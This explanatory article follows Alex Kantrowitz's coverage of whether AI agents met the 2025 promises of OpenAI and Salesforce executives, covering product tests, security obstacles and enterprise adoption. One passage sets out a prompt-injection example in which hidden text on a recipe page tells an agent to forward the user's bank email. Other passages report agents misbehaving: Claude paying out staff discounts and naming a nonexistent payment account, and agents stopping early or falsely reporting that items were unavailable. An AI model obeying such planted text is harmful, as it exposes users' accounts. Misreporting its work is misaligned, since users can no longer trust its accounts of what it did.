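# Alex Kantrowitz on AI agents: how Big Technology judged the promises of 2025

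## Who is Alex Kantrowitz, and what was promised of AI agents for 2025?

Alex Kantrowitz is an American technology journalist who writes the newsletter Big Technology and hosts Big Technology Podcast. He began by covering the largest technology companies and has since devoted much of his work to the companies that build artificial intelligence. At the start of 2025, several AI executives forecast that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, would begin to do people's work within the year. Kantrowitz followed the forecast through 2025 and into 2026, often in conversation with people who stood to gain if it came true.

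### Career and formats

Kantrowitz worked in advertising before he became a journalist. In 2022 he told The Rebooting Show, a podcast about the media business, that he had been an ad buyer and then sold advertising software at Operative, where he also wrote for its marketing publication. The industry was moving to programmatic advertising, in which software buys the ad space that people used to reserve by phone. When he wrote about the change, an executive took him aside and asked why the company was publishing articles about something that threatened to replace it. He then spent a couple of years at the trade magazine Ad Age and five at BuzzFeed News in San Francisco.

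His book about the tech giants, *Always Day One*, came out in April 2020, and he left BuzzFeed soon afterwards. Roush (2020), in *Tech reporter Kantrowitz launches Big Technology*, reported that he started the newsletter that July. Kantrowitz thought the technology press had grown frenzied about politics and lost interest in innovation, and he wanted to write about both more calmly. In his welcome note, he described Big Technology as "not beholden to narrative, corporate interest, or ideology". He had 93,000 subscribers by late 2022. Roush (2023), in *Kantrowitz expands Big Technology*, reported more than 145,000 readers a year later, when Kantrowitz added a paid tier at $90 a year.

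The podcast followed the newsletter by a few weeks. Its long interviews have included the heads of most of the leading AI laboratories. Big Technology lists Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among past guests. On Fridays Kantrowitz discusses the week's news, usually with Ranjan Roy, who writes the newsletter Margins. M.G. Siegler, who writes another newsletter, Spyglass, joins him once a month to discuss the big companies' strategy. Kantrowitz mostly asks questions in the interviews and shares the discussion with Roy on Fridays, so his newsletter columns are the most reliable guide to his own views.

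### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools or a computer. The model itself only produces text. A chatbot shows that text to the user, then waits for a reply. In an agent, a surrounding program treats some of the text as commands, such as opening a web page or clicking a button. The program carries out each command and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next command. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or somebody stops it.

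Suppose a traveller wants two nights in Lisbon in May, near a conference hall, for under 180 euros a night. A chatbot can describe the neighbourhoods and suggest hotels, and if it can search the web it can quote prices, but the traveller still makes the booking. An agent has to open a booking site, enter the city, pick the dates in a pop-up calendar and sort through the results. Suppose one hotel charges a city tax that takes it over the limit, and another is cheap because the guest cannot cancel. The agent has to guess which the traveller would prefer, or stop and ask. It then has to enter the guest's name and card number, submit the payment, and check that the confirmation shows the right dates.

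Some agents do this by sending requests directly to the booking company's software, which works well where the company has built such a connection. A computer-use agent instead uses the website as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. It can in principle use any site, but it can fail on a badly designed calendar. It also reads whatever is on the page, including text that somebody has hidden there so that the model will mistake it for an instruction from its user. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. If a chatbot gives bad advice about hotels, the traveller has time to reconsider, but an agent with a saved credit card may book the room before the traveller can do so.

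Agents are also more likely to fail at tasks that take many actions. If a booking takes twenty actions, and the agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time but can never repair a mistake, it succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. At 99 per cent per action, the figure rises to about 82 per cent. Real agents notice and correct some of their errors, so these estimates are too pessimistic, but they help explain how a product can look competent at almost every step of a demonstration and still fail to book the room.

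The industry used the word "agent" more loosely. At an AI Engineer conference in early 2025, the speaker known as swyx showed a slide with nine descriptions of an agent, including any language model that uses tools. By that definition, a chatbot with a search button qualifies. Anyone who forecast "agents" for 2025 could therefore easily claim success, so the forecasts are worth judging only by the work they said agents would do.

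### Altman, Weil and Benioff

Later assessments keep returning to a phrase from Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In "Reflections", a post of 6 January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that in the coming year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", and that they might "materially change the output of companies". The second claim is much stronger than the first. A single firm would satisfy the first if it gave an agent standing work, with a person to assign and review it as for a junior employee. The second requires a change large enough to measure. Evidence for it would be that firms using agents produced noticeably more per employee than similar firms that did not, with some reason to think the agents were the cause. Because Altman wrote "may", neither claim can be strictly refuted, though it is hard to believe that he would open the year with a possibility he thought remote.

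A month later, in "Three Observations", Altman was more exact and more modest. He asked readers to imagine an agent that could eventually do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience can do on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He gave no date. He also expected people to spend their time in 2025 mostly as they had in 2024, which fits poorly with a material change in what companies produce. In June, in "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that agents capable of "real cognitive work" had arrived. His example was computer code, and he gave no figure for the output of companies.

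Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, made a plainer promise on 21 January 2025 in Davos, where the World Economic Forum meets. According to Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), Weil thought 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you". He mentioned filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, and added, "We're going to be able to do that, no question." In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport later listed booking hotel rooms among Weil's examples, but the Axios report mentions restaurants and not hotels. Either kind of booking can test the promise, because we can check whether the reservation was made.

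Weil did not specify the conditions. A fair test would measure how often an agent on sale before the end of 2025 could finish a job for an ordinary customer, on a handful of popular websites, without the customer taking over. It would also compare the time taken with that of doing the job by hand, since an agent that needs watching for ten minutes doesn't save the customer any trouble. Weil went further at a conference in Las Vegas on 11 March, where he looked forward to people sending off many agents at once, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025*. People would use agents this way only if they trusted them enough to leave them unsupervised.

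Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, made the largest claim. Salesforce sells software for managing customers and had recently launched Agentforce, a platform for building agents. Benioff (2024), in *How the Rise of New Digital Workers Will Lead to an Unlimited Age*, described agents as "digital labor" that companies could expand without hiring. TIME, which Benioff owns, published the essay and reprinted it on 27 January 2025 as *The digital labor revolution*. Between the two printings, he told fellow executives at Davos that they would be the last to manage only humans. Burleigh (2025), in *Marc Benioff says that from now on CEOs will no longer lead...*, reported that Salesforce aimed to get a billion agents to its customers over the following year.

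"Revolution" has no threshold, and the multi-trillion-dollar value that Benioff put on digital labor, according to The Letter Two's *Salesforce's Next Big Challenge* (2025), has no date. The promise of a billion agents has both a threshold and a date, but whether it is met depends on what one counts. Salesforce (2025) announced on 26 February that it had closed 5,000 Agentforce deals since October, more than 3,000 of them paid; a billion agents would mean 200,000 per deal. Benioff's own essay offers a more useful standard. It describes a retailer whose agents answer customers, watch the stock, reorder goods and deal with shippers "all without human intervention". If agents are labor in the sense that employers buy it, such a retailer should be able to show how much of that work they finished alone and how its payroll or sales changed.

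People had already objected to the vocabulary. Burleigh recalled that Lattice, a maker of personnel software, announced in 2024 that it would give digital workers official employee records and managers, then dropped the plan three days later after an online outcry. Axios objected that language like Benioff's would make anxious people more uneasy and confuse the debate about the future of labor. Benioff insisted at Davos that agents would support employees, not replace them, so it is unclear whether his revolution would mean fewer workers or busier companies.

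Mike Krieger, then chief product officer of Anthropic, was less confident. In December 2024 he said that agents were at least a year away from being autonomous, as Axios' *AI+ SF Summit* (2024) reported. Anthropic was selling into the same market as OpenAI, so commercial pressure did not rule out caution. The bolder forecasts cannot be excused as what everyone believed at the time.

### Access and sponsors

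Kantrowitz's own expectations for 2025 are only partly on record. In Big Technology's *Seven Predictions for Tech in 2025*, he described 2024 as a year of calm, sustained progress in which AI models and applications had advanced meaningfully. The notes to Big Technology Podcast's *2024 In Review, 2025 Predictions* list a debate with the journalist Casey Newton over whether agents would take off, but don't give either man's answer. The 2022 interview shows more clearly how he judges technology. He was enthusiastic about the image generator DALL-E because he had used it to illustrate his own stories, and dismissive of blockchain applications because none had given him the same delight. He also said that AI in journalism would help writers, not replace them.

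Kantrowitz has close contact with the people he covers. In *Introducing the Big Technology Podcast*, Kantrowitz (2020) wrote that he wanted to make public what people in technology say in private. He told The Rebooting Show that a podcast could win over people who would otherwise not talk to an independent reporter. In June 2026 he held a one-day summit in San Francisco, with Brockman and Krieger among the speakers.

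Companies that sell AI also help to fund Big Technology. The issue of 16 January 2026, *AI and the Age of Individual Empowerment*, by Kantrowitz (2026), carried an advertisement in which Resolve AI promised that its agents would find the causes of software failures 72 per cent faster. The issue of 26 June, *AI Budget Increases, Fable's Potential, AI's Cyber Frontier* (2026), included a podcast episode with executives of the software company Hyland and one of their customers on how to make AI work in large companies. Big Technology labels both as sponsored. Kantrowitz has sold sponsored interviews since 2023, when the first guests were the founders of EZ Newswire, according to the company's *Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology Launches New Sponsored Video Interview Series* (2023).

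This could soften his coverage. An executive who disliked the last interview can decline the next one, and Kantrowitz, who runs the publication alone, has no colleague to send instead. A summit increases the dependence, because people buy tickets to see the speakers. Big Technology promised in its invitation that Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, would discuss his firm's new "super-agent", which is effectively a product name. The June newsletter billed Krieger as "the person building Anthropic's next breakout product", though a reporter should wait to see whether a product breaks out. These are blurbs, not reporting, but they are published under Kantrowitz's name and present the guests' hopes as fact.

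The counterargument is that an hour with an executive can produce claims specific enough to check. At the summit, Brockman estimated that perhaps 10 or 20 million people were using agents. Aaron Levie, who runs the file-storage company Box, said that its first AI feature used at most about 20,000 tokens on a task (a token is a word or a piece of one) and that its latest agents might use five million. An outsider would struggle to get either figure another way. Kantrowitz also features people who disagree. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Meta, told the same audience that the hacking skill of Anthropic's newest model, which had alarmed the White House, was the best in public hands but not unprecedented. Yann LeCun, another past guest on the podcast, has argued for years that language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence.

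The January issue is some evidence that sponsors do not sway Kantrowitz's coverage. He wrote in his column that companies' efforts to adopt AI had often been slow and ineffective, and the column ran above an advertisement for Resolve AI, which sells AI to companies. One issue cannot settle the matter, and the influence of access is harder to detect than that of advertising, since it would show mainly in questions he did not ask. But the arrangement is common in journalism and can be useful. Qualcomm, the chipmaker, sponsored the Davos session at which Weil said "no question", and that remark is still the easiest of the three promises to check against the finished product.

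## What did Big Technology make of the agents when they appeared?

Kantrowitz and Roy were disappointed with AI agents before 2025 began. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that could operate a computer. That week's Friday episode of Big Technology Podcast was *AI Agents’ Shaky Debut, Musk and Putin, Perplexity vs. The Media*. Its notes list a segment on why the hosts were "underwhelmed with AI agents so far" and another on the long-term case for agents, but give no reasons for either. Few listeners could have checked the verdict themselves, because Anthropic offered computer use only through an API, a connection for programmers to build on. That kept adoption fairly limited, according to Every's *We Tried OpenAI's New Agent*.

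### Operator

A computer-use agent runs the usual loop of command and result using screenshots. With each screenshot, the software sends the model the user's request and a record of the agent's actions so far. The model replies with a single action, such as a click at a given point on the screen, and the software performs it and takes a new screenshot. To put onions in an online basket, the agent has to click on the search box, type the word, start the search, scroll through the results, pick a product, click the button to add it and check that the basket has changed. Adding one item therefore takes about seven actions, and the software has to wait for the model each time.

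OpenAI released its own computer-use agent, Operator, on 23 January 2025, two days after Weil's promise in Davos. It was a research preview for American subscribers who paid $200 a month. In *Introducing Operator*, Willison (2025) noted how closely it resembled Anthropic's demonstration of the previous October. He also quoted Altman, who defined agents in the launch video as systems that "can do work for you independently".

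OpenAI's own tests were encouraging for websites but much less so for computers in general. DeepLearning.AI's *Computer Use Gains Momentum* reported that the model behind Operator completed 87 per cent of the tasks in WebVoyager, which tests work on websites, and 38.1 per cent in OSWorld, which also covers desktop programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 22 per cent on OSWorld. On WebVoyager, Operator barely beat Google DeepMind's prototype Mariner, which scored 83.5 per cent. These scores are now out of date. People complete about 72 per cent of OSWorld's tasks, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported 75 per cent for its model GPT-5.4 on a revised version of the test.

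The day after the launch, Kantrowitz and Roy discussed a question that the notes to Big Technology Podcast's *DeepSeek Rises, Stargate Drama, OpenAI’s Operator Debuts* (2025) phrase as "Will people want Operator?" No benchmark covers that question. Someone could think the agent capable and still answer no, if people hardly minded doing the errands it took over.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, tried OpenAI's Operator and reported the results in *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end* (Lee, 2025). OpenAI's launch video had shown Operator ordering groceries from a handwritten list of five items. Lee gave it a list of sixteen. Operator included several items he had not ticked, read "(5)" after bananas as 15 and left out the Cheerios. Once he had corrected the list, it found the right branch of his supermarket and put thirteen of the sixteen items in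 the basket. On a second attempt, the site logged the agent out partway through, and it then wrongly reported that the store would not deliver some of the items. Filling the basket took more than half an hour and several interventions, while Lee did the same order by hand in under four minutes.

The test covered only one man's shopping, but it used the task OpenAI had chosen for its own demonstration, with a more realistic list. Agents from Anthropic and the Chinese startup Manus did even worse. Lee expected the developers to fix such faults but doubted that the products would catch on, because he saw no benefit to the customer in using a website through an agent.

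### Alexa+ and the value of context

Kantrowitz (2025) gave his own view most fully in *The Tech Giants All Want to Build The Same AI Assistant*, a column of 28 February 2025. Two days earlier, Amazon had presented Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant rebuilt around language models. On stage, Amazon's executives had Alexa call a cab, look up baseball tickets, reserve a restaurant table and send a text message. Kantrowitz called the presentation slick but much like those he had seen from Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All of them wanted an assistant that understood a person's circumstances and got things done in the real world. "To date, none have fully delivered," he wrote. Operator had been on sale for five weeks by then, so he evidently did not think it had fully delivered either.

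Kantrowitz nevertheless thought Amazon had a chance. It had shown a working product and promised to release it the next month, whereas others had shown videos. It knew what its customers bought, watched and listened to. It also had more than 600 million Alexa devices in use, which a software update could improve all at once. In the best case, he imagined, Alexa might call a repairman and have the right part delivered as he arrived. Amazon's main weakness was that it made no phone. Outside the home, people would have to open an app or website to reach Alexa, while Apple's and Google's assistants came with the phone. Kantrowitz reserved judgement until the public could use it.

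By his argument, an agent's usefulness depends largely on the information it has about its user. Lee's test of Operator mostly measured whether an agent could read a list and press the right buttons. An agent might do that perfectly and still buy the wrong peanut butter, whereas Amazon has years of orders that it can use to identify the right one.

Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, and Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa, came on the podcast the following week. According to the notes to Big Technology Podcast's *How Amazon Rebuilt Alexa From The Ground Up*, they explained how Amazon had blended a deterministic system with generative AI. A deterministic system always responds to the same command in the same way, while a language model can handle requests nobody foresaw but may interpret the same words differently on different days. Amazon needed both because customers who had been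 turning off their lights by voice for years would not accept a more capable assistant that sometimes failed to do it.

Kantrowitz interviewed Hassabis at Google's I/O developer conference in May 2025. Google advertised the interview as "a visionary conversation about the future of AI", a promotional description that did not mention agents. Kantrowitz's February column is much better evidence of what he thought of the products.

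### Claude's shop and ChatGPT Agent

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people filled the fridge. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claude for the job. Claude had sold metal cubes at a loss, given discounts to staff who argued for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

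Andon Labs had seen similar trouble in Vending-Bench, its simulation in which a model manages stock, suppliers and prices for a vending machine over a long period. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, models could do the individual tasks but had difficulty staying coherent from one to the next. On 4 July, Kantrowitz and Roy discussed the office shop in the Big Technology Podcast episode "$100 Million AI Engineers, Vending Machine Claude, Legend Of Soham". The shop was a closer test of Altman's hope that agents would join the workforce than any single errand, because a shopkeeper has to deal with the effects of earlier pricing decisions.

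On 17 July OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT Agent, and the Friday edition covered it the next day. The new product combined Operator with Deep Research, which reads many web pages and writes a report. Operator had been slow with long articles because it had to scroll through them, and Deep Research was poor at pressing buttons. OpenAI trained one model to use a text browser, a visual browser and a command line, and to choose among them.

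Lee (2025), in *ChatGPT Agent*, gave the agent the same shopping list and reported that it now read fifteen of the sixteen items correctly, missing only the onions, and put all fifteen in the basket. He called this a dramatic improvement in a month, but still did not trust the agent with anything important. He also thought that even a flawless version would struggle to attract users, because shoppers would have to write down which brands they preferred and when they would accept a generic product to save a dollar, which would take longer than choosing the items themselves. This objection is weaker against Amazon, for the reason Kantrowitz gave in February.

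One missing item in sixteen raises much the same question as OpenAI's own demonstration, in which a presenter said the agent "got 98% of the numbers right". The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) asked how much such errors matter. In a spreadsheet of 200 figures, that rate would leave four wrong. Nobody would know which four, so somebody would have to check all 200, and the agent may save very little work.

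Even a small error rate per action makes a long task likely to fail. An agent that gets each action right 95 per cent of the time would complete the twenty-action hotel booking only about 36 per cent of the time. A grocery order of sixteen items, at seven actions an item, takes 112 actions, and an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time would complete it in only about a third of its attempts. This arithmetic is a general explanation of the agents' failures, and Kantrowitz is not known to have made the argument himself.

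The calculation rules out recovery and also assumes that errors are independent, but real errors cluster. Suppose an agent gets every action right on half of all websites and 90 per cent of actions right on the other half. Its average is still 95 per cent, but it now completes 56 per cent of twenty-action tasks, because it completes all of them on the easy sites and about 12 per cent on the hard ones. A customer who shops on an easy site would think the product excellent.

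Recovering from mistakes can matter even more. If an agent errs on 5 per cent of its actions but notices and repairs four mistakes out of five, only 1 per cent of its actions leave lasting damage, and its success rate over twenty actions rises from 36 to 82 per cent. Developers can greatly improve an agent by teaching it to check its work, even if it presses the wrong button as often as before. But checking takes time, and some mistakes are hard to see. A failed login produces a message on the screen, while an agent that leaves onions out of a grocery order will notice only if it compares the basket with the original list. Some mistakes also can't be repaired. An agent that sends a payment to the wrong person may be unable to get the money back, even if it notices at once.

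### Thinking and doing

By 22 August Kantrowitz and Roy were asking on the Friday edition whether people needed AI agents at all, and discussing "thinking versus doing" AI. Whatever they made of the distinction, it is useful to separate products that leave the user to act on an answer from products that act themselves. Lee's reviews divide this way. He recommended Deep Research, a thinking product, in February and rejected Operator, a doing product, in June, though the same company made both.

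Many researchers were similarly cautious that month. Goldman (2025), in *From OpenAI to Nvidia researchers agree AI agents have a long way*, reported from a summit at the University of California, Berkeley, where speakers were optimistic about the future of agents but conceded that existing ones fell short of the publicity. Several pointed to "narrow wins" in fields such as coding. Coding suits agents because they can run what they have written and see whether it works.

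In September, Kantrowitz wrote in *The Three Faces Of Generative AI* (2025) that people had settled on three main uses for language models: getting things done, developing their thoughts, and love and companionship. He put getting things done first, but having a chatbot draft a letter also counts as getting things done, so the order doesn't show that he thought agents had arrived.

### Alexa+ in use, and Atlas

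Panay returned to the podcast on 22 October, nearly eight months after the column in which Kantrowitz had reserved judgement. In the meantime, a reporter from Fortune (2025) had tried Alexa+ and found it irritating in small ways. When Spotify stopped working properly, Alexa advised unplugging the speaker and plugging it in again. The reporter expressed surprise, and Alexa's reply amounted to "It's your problem not mine." Panay told the reporter that Amazon was testing how much personality people wanted. The exchange is little evidence of whether Alexa can arrange a repair, but it involved the kind of ordinary household request on which Amazon had built its business.

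OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025, and Kantrowitz and Roy discussed it three days later. Kantrowitz had already discussed with Siegler in July whether AI browsers were worth having. In Atlas's agent mode, which was available to paying subscribers, ChatGPT could open tabs and click through sites where the user was already logged in. OpenAI again used groceries as its example. A user planning a dinner party could give ChatGPT a recipe and have it order the ingredients for home delivery. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) warned that agent mode was an early version and might make mistakes on complex tasks.

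The blogger Zvi, in *Cloud Compute Atlas*, found Atlas better than ChatGPT Agent but not ready to be anybody's main browser. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* predicted that agent mode would need at least a few more model upgrades before it worked as advertised. Platformer also quoted Evans, who thought OpenAI wanted Atlas in order to reach users directly and collect data. On that view, OpenAI could gain from the browser even if few people used the agent.

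OpenAI kept working on the agent for a few months. In February 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, it reduced the agent's "laziness", its tendency to stop early on tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails. In July OpenAI announced that it would close Atlas on 9 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) interpreted this as a reorganisation, since OpenAI was moving the browsing agent into a new ChatGPT desktop application. OpenAI had also stopped offering Operator separately after six months. It clearly still wanted an agent that could use the web, but it had twice failed to establish one as a separate product.

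### Hidden instructions and closed doors

Two obstacles would have remained even if the agents had never missed an item. One is prompt injection, which works because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as a single stream of text, with no reliable separation between instructions and information. For example, a recipe page could contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI reading it to open the user's mail and forward the latest message from the bank. A person wouldn't see the instruction, but an agent might obey it, and could forward the message if it were logged into the user's accounts.

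OpenAI acknowledged that it could not rule this out. It had spent thousands of hours attacking its own agent to find weaknesses, and wrote that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". In Atlas, it stopped the agent from running code in the browser or downloading files, and made it pause on sensitive sites such as banks until the user was watching. Users could also run the agent while logged out of their accounts. Each of these measures makes the agent less convenient. A logged-out agent cannot order from a shop that requires an account, and a user who has to watch the agent saves little effort by using it.

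Lee's July test shows how a safety monitor can block legitimate requests. ChatGPT Agent spent six minutes on his groceries and then stopped, because a separate safety monitor had blocked the login page. His supermarket, Harris Teeter, belongs to Kroger, and customers log in through Kroger's website. The monitor classified the Kroger page as unrelated to anything Lee had asked for. He got past it by telling the agent to let him log in. The monitor then flagged a visit to Amazon, though Lee had asked the agent to buy a light bulb there. A looser monitor would have let both requests through, along with more of the attacks it was meant to stop.

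The other obstacle is that a website's owner may not want agents on it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser Comet could shop on Amazon for a logged-in customer. Amazon alleged that Comet disguised its agent as a person using an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should be able to do what the customer may do. A year later United Airlines banned agents from booking flights on its site.

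Both companies cited safety and privacy. Battelle (2026), in *The AI Debate*, dismissed this as a pretext and argued that United wanted to keep control of its customers and its data about them. He doubted that such bans would last. The commercial motive is plausible, because a shopper who sends an agent never sees the advertisements or the offer of a better seat. But the security concern is also real, according to OpenAI's own account of what a hidden instruction can do, and a company can have both motives.

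Amazon's position is less contradictory than it looks. Alexa+ also runs errands with other businesses, but thousands of outside services had already chosen to connect to Alexa, as Kantrowitz noted in February 2025. Amazon could argue that an agent should use a service only with that service's permission. If courts and customers accept that rule, the number of errands an agent can run will depend on how many companies let it in, however good its model is.

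## Why did companies struggle with agents while individuals got results?

In his column of 16 January 2026, Kantrowitz tried to explain why increasingly capable AI had changed so little in most large companies. He argued that adoption was splitting in two. Companies were eager for the technology but struggling to use it well, while individual workers were getting results "without waiting for permission". He called the outcome an age of individual empowerment.

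### The argument of January 2026

According to the column, company-wide projects run into old habits, security questions, lawyers and the difficulty of predicting a model's mistakes. Suppose a manufacturer wants an agent to answer suppliers who ask about late payments. Somebody has to decide which financial records it may read and whether it may promise a date. The lawyers will ask who is liable if that date is wrong, and the accounts department has to change how it works. Any of these people can delay the project, and few gain much by hurrying.

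A person working alone faces smaller versions of the same obstacles. Kantrowitz's example was a worker who has Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analyse a folder of spreadsheets and build a dashboard from them. She already has the spreadsheets, so nobody needs to approve access. She knows roughly what March sales should be and will probably notice if the dashboard shows twice as much. That same week, Anthropic had released Claude Cowork, a similar tool for office workers who do not program. In the demonstration, it read transcripts of the user's meetings and gave advice on being more effective in them.

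Kantrowitz expected workers who mastered such tools to pull far ahead of colleagues who did not. Programmers were already running several agents at once and checking their output, and he thought other office work might go the same way. He also expected these workers to bring in prototypes that would not otherwise exist, which would put pressure on slow companies and make some managers uncomfortable. He acknowledged that companies might catch up in time.

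The column offers an explanation but no measurements, and its examples of office work come largely from a product that had been out for a few days. Evidence from other sources bears on most parts of that explanation, beginning with the premise that companies were failing.

### The 95 per cent

The best-known evidence for that premise came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It reported that 95 per cent of organisations were getting "zero return" on generative AI, despite $30 billion to $40 billion of investment. The figure spread after Estrada (2025) wrote about it in Fortune on 18 August.

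The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. Estrada instead cited 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. If the 5 per cent who succeeded came from the 52 organisations, they were two or three companies. The sample was not random, but even if it had been, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 16 per cent.

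The definition of success also changes. The report's summary contrasts the 95 per cent of organisations that got nothing with the 5 per cent of "integrated AI pilots" that were extracting millions in value, so one figure counts organisations and the other counts pilots. A company that ran ten pilots, dropped nine and made a good profit from the tenth would be a success if counted as an organisation, but mostly a failure if its pilots were counted separately. Estrada used a third standard, describing the successful 5 per cent as pilots that achieved rapid revenue acceleration. A company that used AI to cut its spending on outside agencies could save millions without meeting that standard.

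The most serious problem with the claim that 95 per cent of pilots fail is that it counts companies that never ran a pilot. In the study, 60 per cent of organisations had evaluated specialised AI systems, 20 per cent had reached a pilot and 5 per cent had put a system into production. On those figures, one pilot in four succeeded, which is a poor rate but well above the 5 per cent that the claim implies.

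Companies may also have been unable to report a return because they had never decided what would count as one. Krieger, Anthropic's product chief, told the Superhuman AI podcast that many had adopted AI two years earlier for fear of missing out, without defining success, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in October. Krieger had little to gain from this criticism, since his own customers were among those companies.

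Analysts at Futuriom, a technology research firm, called the 95 per cent figure inflated and pointed out that the MIT group had ties to vendors of AI agents, according to the podcast SuperDataScience. The report blames a "learning gap", meaning that most AI systems do not remember feedback or adapt to the company using them. Vendors of agents promise to fix this, so the conflict of interest matters. The diagnosis may still be correct, and it will be familiar to anyone who has had to correct the same chatbot error repeatedly. But the study covered generative AI of all kinds, so it cannot show how agents in particular performed.

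Levie, whose company Box sells AI features to businesses, came on Big Technology Podcast on 17 September to answer the study. The episode notes mention a rebuttal but don't give its reasoning. They list chapters on whether companies should build AI systems themselves or buy them, on "Pilots, failures, and early adoption" and on how new technology spreads. The chapters suggest that Levie treated the failures as normal for a young technology. This is a reasonable reply to the figure, though Box also needs its customers to be patient.

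Levie had better evidence from his own company. A week later, *Software finally eats services* (Levie, Sinofsky and colleagues, 2025) discussed how AI now produced a third of the code Box shipped. That figure shows real use across a company, but not the return. Box would need to show that it released more or better software for the same money, after counting the hours its engineers spent reviewing AI-written code. By April 2026, in a16z's *AI Inside the Enterprise* (2026), Levie was discussing why most AI projects in large organisations fail, so he evidently did not think the problem was an artefact of one weak study.

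### Habits, data and mistakes

Altman was less willing than Levie to accept that companies were getting poor returns. In December, Kantrowitz (2025) asked him in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win* how models could be so much better than the use people made of them, and brought up the MIT finding. Altman replied that businesses told him they would pay ten times the price. But he agreed that the models could do much more than most people asked of them.

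Kantrowitz had cited GDPval, OpenAI's own test, in which experts compare a model's work with that of other professionals. GPT-5, released in the summer, had equalled or beaten the professionals on 38.8 per cent of tasks, and the new GPT-5.2 did so on 70.9 per cent. Altman noted that the tasks were small and well defined, and that they did not include teamwork or open-ended projects. This made them much like the jobs in Kantrowitz's column, but unlike the supplier project.

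Altman attributed the gap to people's habits. Someone who has always asked a junior analyst for a slide deck keeps doing so. He admitted that he still worked much as he always had, although he knew he could be using AI far more. This weakens one step in Kantrowitz's argument. Individuals do control their own habits, as he wrote, but most of them don't change them. The column compares companies in general with individuals who have already changed. Comparing keen workers with keen companies would be fairer and would probably show a smaller difference.

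The point about data is more convincing. Levie explained in CXOTalk's *Why Enterprise AI Agents Lag Outside Engineering* that a programmer's agent could read the whole codebase, while employees outside engineering have to ask permission for the data an agent needs. He expected the gap to take years to close. The worker with the folder of spreadsheets avoids the delay only when the task needs nothing outside that folder. An agent answering the manufacturer's suppliers needs the payment records, and the worker needs permission to share those, just as the company's pilot team does.

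Some individuals avoid legal questions by using AI at work without asking their employers. Fortune (2025) reported the MIT group's finding that employees used personal chatbot accounts for work at more than 90 per cent of companies, often without the IT department's approval, while only 40 per cent of companies had official subscriptions. The first figure includes companies where only a handful of employees did this. Still, the finding qualifies Kantrowitz's remark that individuals face fewer legal complications. An employee who pastes a client list into a personal account skips legal review, but her employer remains responsible for the list.

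Kantrowitz's claim that people can spot a model's errors in their own field is plausible, and the MIT report gives an example of someone acting on that judgement. A corporate lawyer preferred a $20-a-month consumer product to the $50,000 contract-analysis tool her organisation had installed, the Law Gazette reported. She was better placed to judge the output than whoever had bought the tool. But spotting errors takes longer in some trades than in others. Engineers can run automatic tests to see whether new code has broken anything. A lawyer has to read the contract because, as Levie pointed out, no such test exists for a document that must also satisfy the other side.

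### Do individual gains add up?

Kantrowitz predicted that skilled individuals would outpace their employers. He did not claim the employers would profit, and there are good reasons they might not.

A consultancy might need fifteen working days to deliver a report, three of which an analyst spends on research and writing. If an agent helps her do that work in one day, she is three times as fast, but the client gets the report after thirteen days, only 13 per cent sooner. The other twelve days are spent waiting for the client's data, a partner's approval and the lawyers. If every analyst speeds up this way but the partner can still approve only four reports a week, unapproved reports will pile up.

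The two days she saves benefit the firm only if it uses them to sell more reports, employ fewer analysts or produce better work that clients will pay more for. If it does none of these, she has an easier week but the firm's profits don't change. The MIT report found a similar pattern, with general tools such as ChatGPT mainly raising individual productivity and having little effect on profit and loss. A company can therefore see no financial return even when AI is helping many of its employees.

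An agent can also save one person time while making more work for others. A manager who has an agent turn rough notes into a twenty-page proposal saves an afternoon, but six colleagues then have to read it and work out which parts reflect his views. If the firm measured only the manager's time, it would record a gain and miss his colleagues' extra work. In a review of 2025, Salesforce used the word "workslop" for low-quality AI output that employees spend hours checking. Salesforce sells centrally managed agents, so it benefits if improvised use looks messy, but the problem exists regardless of how Salesforce describes it.

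These objections apply less to a worker who can finish a whole job alone. The prototypes Kantrowitz expected are an example, since an employee who builds a working product does not have to wait for a programmer. The company benefits too if it then sells the product. But first somebody has to connect the prototype to the company's data, check its security and maintain it, so it joins the queue with the company's other projects.

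### Who pays for the individual's bargain?

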